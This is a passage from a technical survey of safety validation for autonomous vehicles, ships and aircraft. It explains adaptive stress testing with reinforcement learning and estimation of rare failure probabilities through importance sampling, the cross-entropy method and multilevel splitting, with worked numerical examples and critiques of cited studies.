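Reinforcement learning treats a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a numerical reward for each step. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. In a search for failures, an adversary chooses disturbances as its actions, and the system under test is part of the adversary's environment. The adversary learns by trial and error to maximize its return, the sum of rewards over a run.

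Adaptive stress testing (AST) sets the rewards so that the most likely failure has the highest return. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the goal as

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … over all runs that end in a failure

where p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of disturbance xₜ in state sₜ. Their reward has three parts:

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every step before the end.
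- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure.
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the step rewards add up to the log probability of the whole disturbance trajectory. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the trajectory with the highest sum is also the most probable.

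The invented probabilities for the crossing show why the reward at the end has to be large. The most ordinary level of a disturbance had probability 0.3, with a natural logarithm of −1.2, and the most extreme level had probability 0.001, with a logarithm of −6.9. If every run lasts the full 50 steps, the step rewards add up to −149 for the run with the pedestrian's five-step lunge and −406 for the run with 50 maximum sensor errors, so the lunge scores higher. But a completely ordinary run with no injury scores −120. Unless the final reward is at least 29 lower for ending without a failure than for ending with one, the adversary scores highest by causing no failure. A miss distance of a few metres is too small to make that difference, so the tester has to scale it up or raise R_E.

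If the gap is large enough and the disturbances account for all the randomness in the simulator, the best policy produces the most likely failure. Training only approximates the best policy, so in practice the result is the most likely failure found during training. Corso and colleagues write the same three terms as a cost to minimise, but give log p a positive sign. Minimising this cost would favour the least likely disturbances, so the sign should be negative.

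Testers adjust the reward terms applied at the end of a run to suit the problem. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) uses a constant penalty for not failing and an optional heuristic to rank the safe runs. Lee and colleagues treat all failures as equally bad, whereas *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) also gives more reward for more severe failures.

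Lee and colleagues end a run when it fails, which creates a less obvious problem. A lunge that causes a collision at step 30 has 60 factors in its probability instead of 100, and the sum of their logs is −101 instead of −149. An equally plausible lunge later in the run gets a worse score only because more ordinary steps came before it. Subtracting the log probability of the most likely disturbance at each step removes this bias, because ordinary steps then score zero.

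### Tree search with random seeds

Lee and colleagues solve the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each round simulates one complete run in four steps:

1. Selection. The program starts at the root of the tree and follows existing branches, choosing at each node the branch with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Here Q is the average return of runs that took the branch, n is the number of those runs, N is the number of visits to the node, and c is a constant that the tester chooses.
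2. Expansion. When it reaches the edge of the tree, the program adds a node.
3. Rollout. It finishes the run with random disturbances.
4. Backpropagation. It uses the return of the run to update Q for every branch along the path.

The square root term raises the scores of branches that the program has rarely tried. Suppose a node has had 100 visits. One branch has an average return of −150 after 60 tries, and another has −155 after 5. With c = 5, the program chooses the first branch again. With c = 10, it chooses the second, which scores −145.4 against −147.2 for the first.

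When disturbances are continuous, a program that tried a new value on every visit to a node would learn little about any of them. Lee and colleagues therefore add a branch to a node only while it has fewer than kNᵃ branches, where N is the number of visits to the node and k and a are settings. With k = 1 and a = 0.5, a node can have 10 branches after 100 visits and 20 after 400.

The program searches a simulator with hidden state by selecting random seeds instead of disturbances. The simulator uses each seed to draw a disturbance from p, then returns the probability of that disturbance, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred. The list of seeds so far identifies the node. Replay requires no extra computation here, unlike in a rapidly exploring random tree, because every round starts from the beginning anyway. The method outputs the list of seeds with the highest return, which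 anyone with the simulator can use to reproduce the failure. Lee and colleagues developed this method for aircraft collision avoidance software that they received as a compiled program. AdaStress, an open-source AST package, also lets the search program choose the random variables directly if the simulator exposes them.

Seeds make rare disturbances hard to find. Consecutive seeds, such as 4171 and 4172, produce unrelated disturbances, so the program can't make a promising one slightly stronger. Random seeds would produce the five-step lunge at a given moment about once in 10¹⁵ runs. A tree search can find it in far fewer runs by keeping the first step of the lunge if it reduces the miss distance, then looking for the next. But each step still takes about 1,000 new seeds, and with k = 1 and a = 0.5, a node needs a million visits before it can have that many branches.

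Corso and colleagues describe a method by Zhang and colleagues (2018) that combines the tree with an optimiser. Each branch stands for a region of possible disturbances, and the optimiser searches for the best trajectory within the chosen regions. This helps most with optimisers that explore little by themselves, and less with CMA-ES, which already explores.

### Policies as neural networks

Deep reinforcement learning stores what the adversary has learned in a neural network. A Q-network takes the state and outputs a value for each possible disturbance: the return the adversary can expect if it applies that disturbance now and the best ones afterwards. Training moves the value towards

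reward for this step + highest value in the next state

Suppose an ordinary step at the crossing leads to a state with a highest value of −90, and a lunge leads to one with −80. The ordinary step has a reward of −2.4 and the lunge −8.1, so their totals are −92.4 and −88.1. The lunge has the higher total, so the network learns to choose it, although it is the less likely step. During training, the program sometimes picks a disturbance at random to keep exploring. It also stores past steps and trains on them repeatedly, which reduces the number of simulations needed.

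A Q-network needs a separate output for every combination of disturbances, which is 100 outputs for the two disturbances at the crossing but a million for six disturbances with 10 levels each. For continuous disturbances, testers use policy-gradient methods, in which the network represents the policy itself. For example, the network might output the centre and width of a bell curve, and the program then draws the pedestrian's acceleration from that curve. Training makes a disturbance more probable if it led to a higher return than expected, and less probable otherwise. This changes only how often the adversary picks the disturbance, and the reward still uses the fixed model p.

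Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits each update because one bad update can ruin a good policy. With a typical setting, the training objective stops increasing once a successful disturbance is 1.2 times as probable as before the update. Trust region policy optimisation, an older method, limits the change with a more complicated calculation. Actor-critic methods train two networks, an actor that chooses disturbances and a critic that estimates the expected return. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also reuses old data and rewards the policy for staying random, which encourages exploration.

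All of these methods assume that the network receives the state. If the simulator exposes only part of it, different situations can produce the same observation. A recurrent policy has an internal memory that it updates at every step, so its choice can depend on earlier observations. Corso and colleagues describe a 2019 version that needs no simulator state. Its network receives only the starting conditions and the previous disturbance, and one trained policy can handle many starting conditions.

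Failures in long runs are hard to find when the reward gives no guidance until a failure occurs. The log-probability terms can make this worse. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that an adversary may learn to take only likely actions and never find a failure. At the crossing, this is the ordinary run with a score of −120. Without a miss distance, the reward does not indicate which departures from that run bring a collision closer.

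Go-Explore deals with this by separating exploration from learning. It first builds an archive of different situations by repeatedly returning to one of them and exploring from there. Once it has found a failure, it trains a policy to reproduce and improve on it. In Koren and Kochenderfer's version, the archive uses the history of disturbances, so it doesn't need the simulator's state.

The backward algorithm suits this last stage. It starts training near the end of a known failure, where only a few good choices remain to be made, and moves the starting point earlier as the policy improves. Unlike the similarly named backward tree search described earlier, it needs a complete failure to start from. That failure can come from a faster, simplified simulator, so the slow, realistic one is needed only for the final training.

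### From the pedestrian crossing to ships

In 2018, Koren and colleagues applied AST, previously used on aircraft, to cars at a pedestrian crossing. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by Monte Carlo tree search, and it used less computation. However, only the deep reinforcement learning method had access to the simulator's state, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the algorithm. In 2020, Koren and Kochenderfer studied the crossing again without using the distance between car and pedestrian to guide the search. Go-Explore found failures in scenarios where other reinforcement learning methods found none.

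The maritime study by Sitorus and colleagues is a much larger test. The ship under test follows a straight route and uses a simple collision-avoidance system. When the system detects a threat, it halves the throttle and turns the ship to starboard by a fixed angle. It reacts to only one other ship at a time, a weakness the researchers knew about beforehand. An earlier version of their method controlled a single adversary ship and caused only near-collisions, so the new version controls two.

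The policy steers the adversary ships indirectly, through their waypoints. Whenever a ship comes within 300 metres of its next waypoint, the policy sets a new one by choosing an angle of up to 30 degrees and a distance. Each ship can receive five new waypoints, so a run contains at most 10 decisions. The ships reach their waypoints at different times, and the policy's input includes a flag for each ship that shows whether it is due for a new waypoint.

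The researchers trained each policy on 100 traffic situations for 10 million decisions. They then counted how many of those situations ended in a collision with the tested ship. The table shows the results of training each method five times.

| Method | Mean score | Lowest to highest | Mean training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO | 66.8% | 64–69% | 5.4 days |
| PPO | 65.2% | 58–71% | 6.0 days |
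| SAC | 51.8% | 43–57% | 7.1 days |

Both versions of PPO clearly did better than SAC. Sitorus and colleagues also credit the recurrent policy's memory with helping it cope with limited observations, but its lead of 1.6 percentage points over the other version of PPO is smaller than the standard error of about 2.4. Memory may have added little because the policy already receives the positions and speeds of all three ships and the commands of the collision-avoidance system. The recurrent scores vary less between training runs, but five runs are too few to be sure of that either.

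The scores are hard to judge. No policy could be expected to reach 100 per cent, because in some situations the adversary ships were too slow or too far away to intercept the tested ship. The study also gives no score for random waypoints, so it doesn't show how much of the 66.8 per cent is due to learning. And because the policies were scored on the situations they trained on, the results are weak evidence of how they would perform in new traffic.

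In the most informative experiment, the researchers changed the collision-avoidance system under test so that it turned to port instead of starboard. A trained recurrent policy's score fell from 68 to 19 per cent. They then trained the policy for another 10 million decisions, using each version of the system in about half of the runs, and it scored 55 per cent on each version.

The policy had evidently learned a lot about which way this particular ship would turn. A company that used one trained policy to compare two versions of its software could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Before retraining, the port-turning version would have looked more than three times as safe as the original, only because the policy hadn't learned how to attack it. A fair comparison needs an adversary trained equally well against each version.

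### Adversarial drivers and learned policies

A similar approach to cars makes the adversary's aggression adjustable. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, train one nearby car to act as an examiner. It can slow down, hold its speed or speed up, and its reward is

sin(α) × adversarial reward + cos(α) × efficiency reward + penalties

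The adversarial reward measures how strongly the examiner affects the tested car's decisions, and the penalties cover collisions, abrupt actions and breaches of driving norms. At α = 0°, the examiner is rewarded only for its own progress. At 45°, the two rewards have equal weight, and at 90° only the adversarial one remains. The network receives α as an input, so one policy covers the whole range.

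Guo and colleagues report that the setting controls the examiner's aggression as intended, and that the tests expose weaknesses in several driving programs at intersections, merges and on highways. An engineer can therefore test a car at graded levels of aggression to see how much it withstands. The test doesn't give the probability of a failure, because nobody knows how often real drivers behave like an examiner set to 45 degrees. Dense reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains adversaries in order to estimate crash rates.

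The system under test may itself be a policy trained by reinforcement learning. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for testing such policies. Most simulators for reinforcement learning have a standard command to reset the simulation and another to advance it by a step. Gimitest wraps both, so a tester can change the starting conditions or the observations without rewriting the simulator. It doesn't yet run tests in parallel, and Gross and colleagues haven't studied it with external simulators such as CARLA.

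Their demonstrations use simple environments and don't search by reinforcement learning, although the tool accepts any search method. In one, a trained policy lands a spacecraft after a push in a random direction, and three programs look for pushes that make it crash or drift out of view. An evolutionary search and a fuzzer, which alters inputs that have already revealed weaknesses, found failures in distinct clusters. Random testing spread more widely and showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the push was down and to the right. Gross and colleagues also describe two existing tools that use reinforcement learning. DeepCollision trains an adversary to change a car's surroundings during a test, and MORLOT uses Q-learning to test several requirements at once.

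### Implausible and unavoidable failures

A trained adversary may find failures that would never happen on a real road or at sea. Sitorus and colleagues criticise earlier maritime work for this. In that work, the adversary set a ship's accelerations at short, fixed intervals, and the ship often steered continuously towards its target or turned violently just before a collision. Waypoints prevent much of this behaviour because a ship has to keep moving towards its destination, and the reward also discourages large changes of course.

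The ships in the new study still do not behave like ordinary traffic, because they have no collision-avoidance systems of their own and the policy earns a reward for putting them on an interception course. The study also does not use a probability model of real shipping, so the failures it finds are counterexamples but do not show which collisions are likely.

The log-probability reward of AST is the more principled way to deal with implausible behaviour, but it depends entirely on the model p. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) notes that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. A simple model can mislead. The one used for the crossing treats sensor errors at different steps as independent, so it gives the run with 50 maximum errors a probability of only 10⁻¹⁷⁶. But if a fault makes the sensor stick at its maximum error in one run in a million, the same run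 has a probability of about 10⁻³², far above the lunge's 10⁻⁶⁵. Unless the tester includes such faults in the model, AST would report the lunge as the most likely failure and could miss the sensor fault completely.

Other failures are realistic but not the fault of the system under test. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment, when no driver could avoid a collision. Ranking failures by probability moves many of these cases down the list but doesn't remove them, since people do step out in front of cars that have no time to stop.

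Comparing a system with another helps show whether a failure was avoidable. Differential adaptive stress testing, also introduced by Lee and colleagues, runs two simulators in parallel, one of the new system and one of a baseline. It rewards the adversary for runs in which the new system fails and the baseline doesn't. If an older version of the braking software avoids the pedestrian, the engineers can't dismiss the new version's collision as inevitable. The method is especially useful for checking whether an update has made something worse, but it can't find a weakness that both versions share.

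Metamorphic testing, which checks how a change to the input affects the outcome, needs no second system. Gross and colleagues used it on a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. They found more than 100 cases in which the policy succeeded from a difficult start but failed from an easier one, with the pole closer to upright. These failures are clearly the policy's fault, because it had succeeded from a harder start. Similarly, a car at the crossing that stops in time for a pedestrian 12 metres ahead but hits one at 15 metres, with everything else equal, would clearly be defective.

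### Repeated failures and the cost of training

Once an adversary has found one way to make the system fail, it tends not to find others. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* lists this tendency to settle on a local optimum among the method's weaknesses. It comes partly from the goal of most-likely failure analysis, which is to find a single failure. Testers can restart training with different random seeds, vary the starting conditions, or penalize failures that resemble earlier ones. The penalty makes the failures more varied but somewhat less likely. None of these measures shows that the adversary has found every kind of failure.

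Training can also take many simulations. With at most 10 decisions in a run, the 10 million decisions in the maritime study required at least a million simulated voyages, and each training run occupied 64 processor cores for most of a week. With a million voyages, an optimiser could have tried 10,000 in each of the 100 traffic situations, but Sitorus and colleagues didn't make that comparison. They chose a policy over tree search because a policy can be reused in new situations without another search. That is a good reason if the company will test many situations against the same software, but the fall to 19 per cent shows that this advantage may be lost when the software changes.

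Reinforcement learning isn't always this slow. CRLFal got quick results on the automatic transmission benchmark, but that benchmark is much simpler than three ships in traffic.

Corso and colleagues also warn that training can be brittle, meaning that small differences in settings or random numbers can change the result. The first time Sitorus and colleagues trained the two versions of PPO, the recurrent policy scored 68 per cent and the ordinary one 58. Over five training runs, the difference shrank to less than 2 points, so the first run alone would have exaggerated the advantage of memory.

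The tester can check each failure by replaying it in the simulator, so bad training doesn't create false counterexamples. But when a policy finds no failures, the tester can't tell from its score alone whether the system is safe or the policy was badly trained.

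## Estimating the probability of rare failures

Optimisers, planners and trained adversaries find failures, but they don't estimate how often the system will fail in service. Plain Monte Carlo estimates this directly by drawing disturbance trajectories from the probability model p, simulating each one, and dividing the number of failures by the number of runs.

With N runs and a small failure probability P, the relative standard error of this estimate is about

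1 / √(N × P)

If each run fails with probability P, N runs produce N × P failures on average, and the accuracy of the estimate of P depends only on how many failures occur. An error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures, or 10⁸ runs when P = 10⁻⁶. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ requires 10ʳ⁺² runs. At 10 seconds per run, 10⁸ runs take 32 years on one processor or 12 days on a thousand.

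### A campaign without failures

Many test campaigns on a mature system end with no failures. The estimated failure probability is then zero, which is not credible, but the runs still set an upper limit. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about exp(−Np). This is 5 per cent when Np is about 3. A tester can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below p after about 3/p runs without a failure, which is 3 million for p = 10⁻⁶. Here, 95 per cent confidence means that if the true probability were one in a million or more, at most one campaign in 20 would complete 3 million runs without a failure. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million runs in total to make the same claim.

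Corso and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality instead. After N runs without a failure, it gives at most a 2exp(−2Np₀²) chance that the failure probability is p₀ or more. Reducing this bound to 5 per cent for p₀ = 10⁻⁶ requires about 1.8 × 10¹² runs, some 600,000 times as many as the 3/p rule requires.

The 3/p rule and Hoeffding's inequality are both valid, but the inequality requires far more runs because it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, including one that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Such a quantity has a standard deviation of 0.5, so distinguishing an average of 10⁻⁶ from zero takes on the order of (0.5/10⁻⁶)² = 2.5 × 10¹¹ runs. An event that happens once in a million runs has a standard deviation of only 0.001, which reduces the number to (0.001/10⁻⁶)² = 10⁶. The 3/p rule accounts for this smaller standard deviation, so there is no reason to use Hoeffding's inequality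 for rare failures.

A Bayesian tester starts with a belief about the failure probability and updates it after each run. If the tester initially treats all probabilities as equally plausible, they again need about 3 million runs. If earlier evidence is worth a million failure-free runs, 2 million more are enough.

Runs on real roads are much slower to collect. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. This would take existing fleets tens and sometimes hundreds of years. By the 3/p rule, ruling out a death rate of one per 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without a death. Measuring such a rate to within 10 per cent takes about 100 deaths, or 10 billion miles. The paper concludes that test-driving alone can't provide enough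 evidence about deaths and injuries.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, by a contributor to a system safety mailing list, objects that this calculation ignores everything about a car except its accident-free miles. Engineers take many precautions when developing a car, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. But the contributor also finds that strong claims remain hard to prove this way, and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

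The targets for aircraft are stricter still. A flight-critical component should have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a 10-hour flight. Three billion failure-free flights of that length would take 3.4 million years. Butler and Finelli (1993) argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing can't establish such figures. In their view, models that extrapolate from a program's growing reliability don't remove the need for excessive testing. They reach the same conclusion about fault-tolerant software, which relies on separately written versions failing independently.

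### Importance sampling

In a simulator, the tester controls the disturbances and can make dangerous ones more common, then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. The tester draws disturbance trajectories from a proposal distribution q instead of p. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by q:

P_fail = Σ p(x) 1{x fails} = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × 1{x fails}

The right-hand side is an average over trajectories drawn from q. To estimate it, the tester samples runs from q, adds up the weights w(x) = p(x)/q(x) of the failing runs and divides by the total number of runs. The expected value of this estimate is P_fail, provided that q can produce every failure that p can.

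Suppose that the pedestrian at the crossing lunges in one run in 10,000, that one lunge in 100 leads to a collision, and that nothing else causes one. The failure probability is 10⁻⁶. If a proposal makes the pedestrian lunge in half of the runs and changes nothing else, one run in 200 ends in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the weighted collision rate is 0.0002/200 = 10⁻⁶, which matches the true failure probability. The tester needs about 20,000 runs to see 100 collisions, instead of about 100 million.

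The ideal proposal produces only failures, each in proportion to its real probability:

q*(x) = p(x) 1{x fails} / P_fail

Every weight then equals P_fail, so a single run would give the exact answer. Testers cannot construct this distribution directly because it depends on P_fail, which they are trying to estimate. Practical methods therefore try to approximate the distribution.

A poor approximation produces very unequal weights. Testers measure the effect of this inequality with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If 99 failures have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 99, the effective sample size is about four, although there are 100 failures. The problem gets worse in long runs because the weight is a product over all the disturbances. If a slight mismatch in each disturbance raises the average squared weight by 10 per cent, the crossing's 100 disturbances together raise it almost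 14,000-fold.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method chooses a proposal from a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves, and repeatedly adjusts its parameters to bring it closer to q*. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q* to the proposal, which is large if the proposal gives little probability to common failures. For bell curves, the best centre is the weighted average of the failing samples.

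The first samples usually contain no failures to average, so the method begins with an easier target. Let z be the average sensor error in a run, scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose the car fails when z exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million runs. From a first batch of 1,000 runs, the method keeps the 10 per cent closest to failure, which have z above 1.28. It then moves the centre of the proposal to their average, about 1.75. If the proposal's width stays fixed, the next three rounds move the centre to about 3.3, 4.8 and 4.96. More than half of the runs then fail, and about 540 more runs give an estimate with a 10 per cent error.

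Corso and colleagues report that testers usually keep 1 to 20 per cent of the runs in each round. Researchers have used the method on aircraft collision avoidance and on cars. The method is limited by its family of distributions, because a few bell curves can't describe the many ways a long run may go wrong.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no such family. It treats a rare failure as a series of less rare steps, using a cost such as the smallest separation between car and pedestrian:

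P_fail = P(c < ε₁) × P(c < ε₂ | c < ε₁) × … × P(c < ε | c < last level)

The program simulates N trajectories drawn from p and keeps the 10% with the lowest cost. The highest cost among these becomes the current level. The program copies the kept trajectories until it has N again, then changes each copy by a random walk that follows the probabilities in p and keeps the cost at or below this level. It sets the next level from the 10% of the new set with the lowest cost, and repeats these steps until the level reaches the failure threshold.

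A failure probability of 10⁻⁶ can be estimated in six steps, as the product of six conditional probabilities of 0.1. If the samples are independent and each step uses N of them, the estimate for each step has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N, and the product has a relative variance of about 54/N. A relative standard error of 10 per cent corresponds to a relative variance of 0.01, which requires 5,400 samples per step, or 32,400 in all. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 3,000 times as many samples for the same error.

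The real saving is smaller because every step of the random walk takes another simulation. With ten steps per copy, the five rounds of copying need 270,000 simulations, which is still over 300 times fewer than 10⁸. The copies also resemble one another, so the true error exceeds 10 per cent unless the walks are long enough to separate them.

Splitting handles many disturbances better than a fitted bell curve does, but the measure used to select runs must guide them towards failure. If the braking software fails only after a sensor freezes, and a frozen sensor has no effect on the separation until the last second, the early rounds may discard every run that would have failed. Structural engineers call this method subset simulation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines it with adaptive importance sampling for systems that have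 several kinds of failure.

### Proposals that depend on the state

A proposal can also react to the run as it unfolds. It might leave the pedestrian alone until the car is too close to stop, and only then make a lunge likely. Let v(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in a failure. The ideal proposal draws disturbance x with probability

q(x | s) = p(x | s) × v(s′) / v(s)

where s′ is the state that x leads to. Suppose v(s) is 0.001, and a disturbance with a probability of 0.01 leads to a state where v is 0.05. The proposal draws it with probability 0.01 × 0.05/0.001 = 0.5. It does so because half of all failures from state s begin with that disturbance.

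*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) proves that this rule reproduces q* when the disturbances account for all the randomness and the next state depends only on the current state and disturbance. When the probabilities along a run are multiplied together, every v cancels except the first, which is P_fail, and the last, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe run. The product is therefore p(x)/P_fail for failures and 0 for safe runs.

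Dynamic programming calculates v, the probability of failure from each state, by working backwards from the states where a run ends. This probability is 1 in a failure state and 0 where a run ends safely. In any other state, it is the average of v over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. An exact v would make sampling unnecessary, because its value at the start is P_fail. When an approximate v is used to guide sampling, the importance weights correct for its errors.

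The number of states limits this calculation. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer tested a car making a left turn at a T-junction and gave each car 900 possible states. Two cars have 810,000 joint states, but five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. They therefore split the scene into pairs, each made up of the tested car and one other, and calculated v for each pair. A neural network trained on simulations of the full scene then learned how much weight to give each pair in each state, and could also learn its own estimate for situations that no pair describes well.

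The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Method | Two cars | Five cars |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| State-dependent proposal | 16.7 | 22.2 |

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer claim an improvement of one to two orders of magnitude over the other importance sampling methods. The improvement over the cross-entropy method was that large, but making all disturbances equally likely did only three to seven times worse. The failures found that way were much less probable, however, so they are less useful for estimating P_fail. In one failure found with the state-dependent proposal, another car signalled a turn but went straight on, and the tested car pulled out in front of it.

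A perfect proposal would cause a collision in every run that starts from a state where one is possible, so a rate of 22 per cent means the learned v was still rough. The method let only one of the other cars misbehave at each step. This reduced the choices from 2,401 to 28 but excluded failures in which two drivers err at the same time. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer left the probability estimate to later work. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) adds a way to reuse what the program learned about one version of a system when testing the next.

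*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) estimates the probability of failure. Its proposal is a neural network that takes the state and outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve for the next disturbance. Training needs examples of failures, which are rare at first, so the method counts near misses as partial failures, by an amount that falls steeply with their distance from failure. It keeps a set of trajectories, replaces them with new ones from the proposal according to their weights, and refits the network to the updated set.

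The test systems were a pendulum that has to stay upright, a car at a pedestrian crossing, aircraft collision avoidance and an F-16's ground collision avoidance system. Their failure probabilities were between 2 and 7 in 100,000. Each method had ten trials of 50,000 runs on each system. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true probability, followed by the spread between trials. The last baseline trains a reinforcement learning policy for importance sampling.

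| Method | Pendulum | Crossing | Collision avoidance | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | −39 ± 99 | 15 ± 36 | 30 ± 55 | 39 ± 88 |
| Cross-entropy method | −54 ± 5 | −22 ± 11 | −18 ± 50 | 63 ± 175 |
| Reinforcement learning | −41 ± 28 | −26 ± 55 | −91 ± 10 | −91 ± 45 |
| State-dependent proposal | −4 ± 6 | −2 ± 13 | −5 ± 27 | 6 ± 10 |

The state-dependent proposal gave the most accurate estimates of all four failure probabilities. Its remaining average errors mean little, because the "true" values come from 10 million plain Monte Carlo runs and are uncertain by 4 to 7 per cent. For the F-16, the learned proposal increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft pulled up, which delayed the manoeuvre. All four probabilities were high enough to check with plain Monte Carlo, but a comparable check for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would take hundreds of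 billions of runs.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Traffic is a harder problem because it is so rarely dangerous. A program that learns a proposal from ordinary driving gets most of its data from moments that have no bearing on a crash. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) estimated at each step whether a crash was possible within about a second, deleted the steps where it wasn't from the training data, and joined up the rest. In one experiment, this removed 99.3 per cent of the steps and reduced the noise in training by a similar proportion. The same algorithm made no progress when trained on all the data.

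The surrounding cars in the simulator behave as real drivers do in recorded traffic, except at selected moments, when one of them makes a dangerous move with a probability set by a learned policy. The policy's reward comes from the formula for the variance of the importance sampling estimate, so it learns to make the estimate precise rather than to cause as many crashes as possible.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested driving software crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of 400-metre drives in normal traffic and in 3.21 × 10⁻³ of them in the learned traffic. Getting an interval of plus or minus 30 per cent around the crash rate took 190 million drives in normal traffic and 91,000 in the learned traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency because the crashes in the learned traffic had unequal weights, and most of them added little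 information. The learned traffic therefore needed about 290 crashes to reach the precision that normal traffic reached with about 30.

Without retraining, the same learned traffic also gave an accurate result for a second driving program, about 1,000 times faster than normal traffic. In a simulation of a roundabout in Germany, the number of drives needed fell from 8.9 million to 3,760. Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to simulated cars around it. Across their simulations and track tests, they report that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

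*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two methods of this kind, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling, to the commercial software of an autonomous lorry. The second method trains a generative model to produce failures. Both methods found failures where plain Monte Carlo found none. The study then looked for common patterns in the sensor noise that led to these failures, to help engineers diagnose the cause. Finding failures doesn't show that either method would estimate the lorry's failure probability correctly.

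### Predicting which runs will fail

Surrogate models can speed up probability estimation as well as the search for failures. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a Gaussian process, as in Bayesian optimisation, but theirs needs to know only whether each run failed. In every round, the program chooses three new runs:

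- one where the prediction is most uncertain,
- one on the predicted boundary between safe and failing conditions,
- one drawn from the predicted failures according to their real-world probability.

All three choices favour likely conditions, at least at first. At the end, the program evaluates the model at 250,000 points, which takes little computation, and adds up the probabilities of the points where the model predicts a failure.

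Moss and colleagues applied this to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft comes in to land. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator. Of the 999 simulations, 571 were failures, and the estimated failure probability was 0.0058. Plain Monte Carlo would have found about six failures in 999 runs, giving an error of around 40 per cent in the estimated probability. The estimate settled after just over 400 simulations. The work is supporting the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

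This is a modest test of rare-event estimation, since about 17,000 plain runs would have given a 10 per cent error. The system also has only two inputs. A grid with 500 values of each is easy to evaluate, but with six inputs it would have more than 10¹⁶ points, so Moss and colleagues recommend other sampling methods for larger problems. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses the learned model to guide the proposal from which runs of the computationally intensive simulator are chosen. Because the simulator is used to check whether each sampled run fails, an error in the model makes the proposal worse but does not directly enter the estimate, as it would if the model's own predictions were counted.

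If the system under test is itself a trained agent, its earlier versions can help. They fail more often, and often in related ways. Uesato and colleagues (2019), whose method Corso and colleagues describe, train a network on those failures to predict the probability P̂(x) that the agent fails under conditions x. They allow for an agent that may behave differently each time, in which case the best proposal is proportional to

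√P̂(x) × p(x)

If the agent fails once in 100 runs under one set of conditions and once in 10,000 under another, the method favours the first by a factor of 10, not 100, because it uses the square root of the failure probability. This makes the method more cautious, which helps when the predictor underestimates a danger, but not if the final agent has acquired a new weakness to which the predictor assigns zero probability.

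### Missing a whole kind of failure

In the cross-entropy example, the car failed when the sensor error z was above 4.75. Suppose it also fails when z is below −4.75, because the sensor then reports obstacles as much too close and the car brakes so hard that another vehicle hits it from behind. The true failure probability is then two in a million. A proposal centred on 4.96 still gives an estimate of one in a million, with an apparent error of 10 per cent.

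In theory the estimate is unbiased, because a bell curve gives every value of z some probability. But this bell curve would produce a value below −4.75 only about once in 7.5 × 10²¹ runs, and that run would have a weight of around 7.5 × 10¹⁵. The estimate is correct on average only because it includes such runs, which nobody will ever see in practice. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem, since it is calculated only from the weights of the runs that were sampled.

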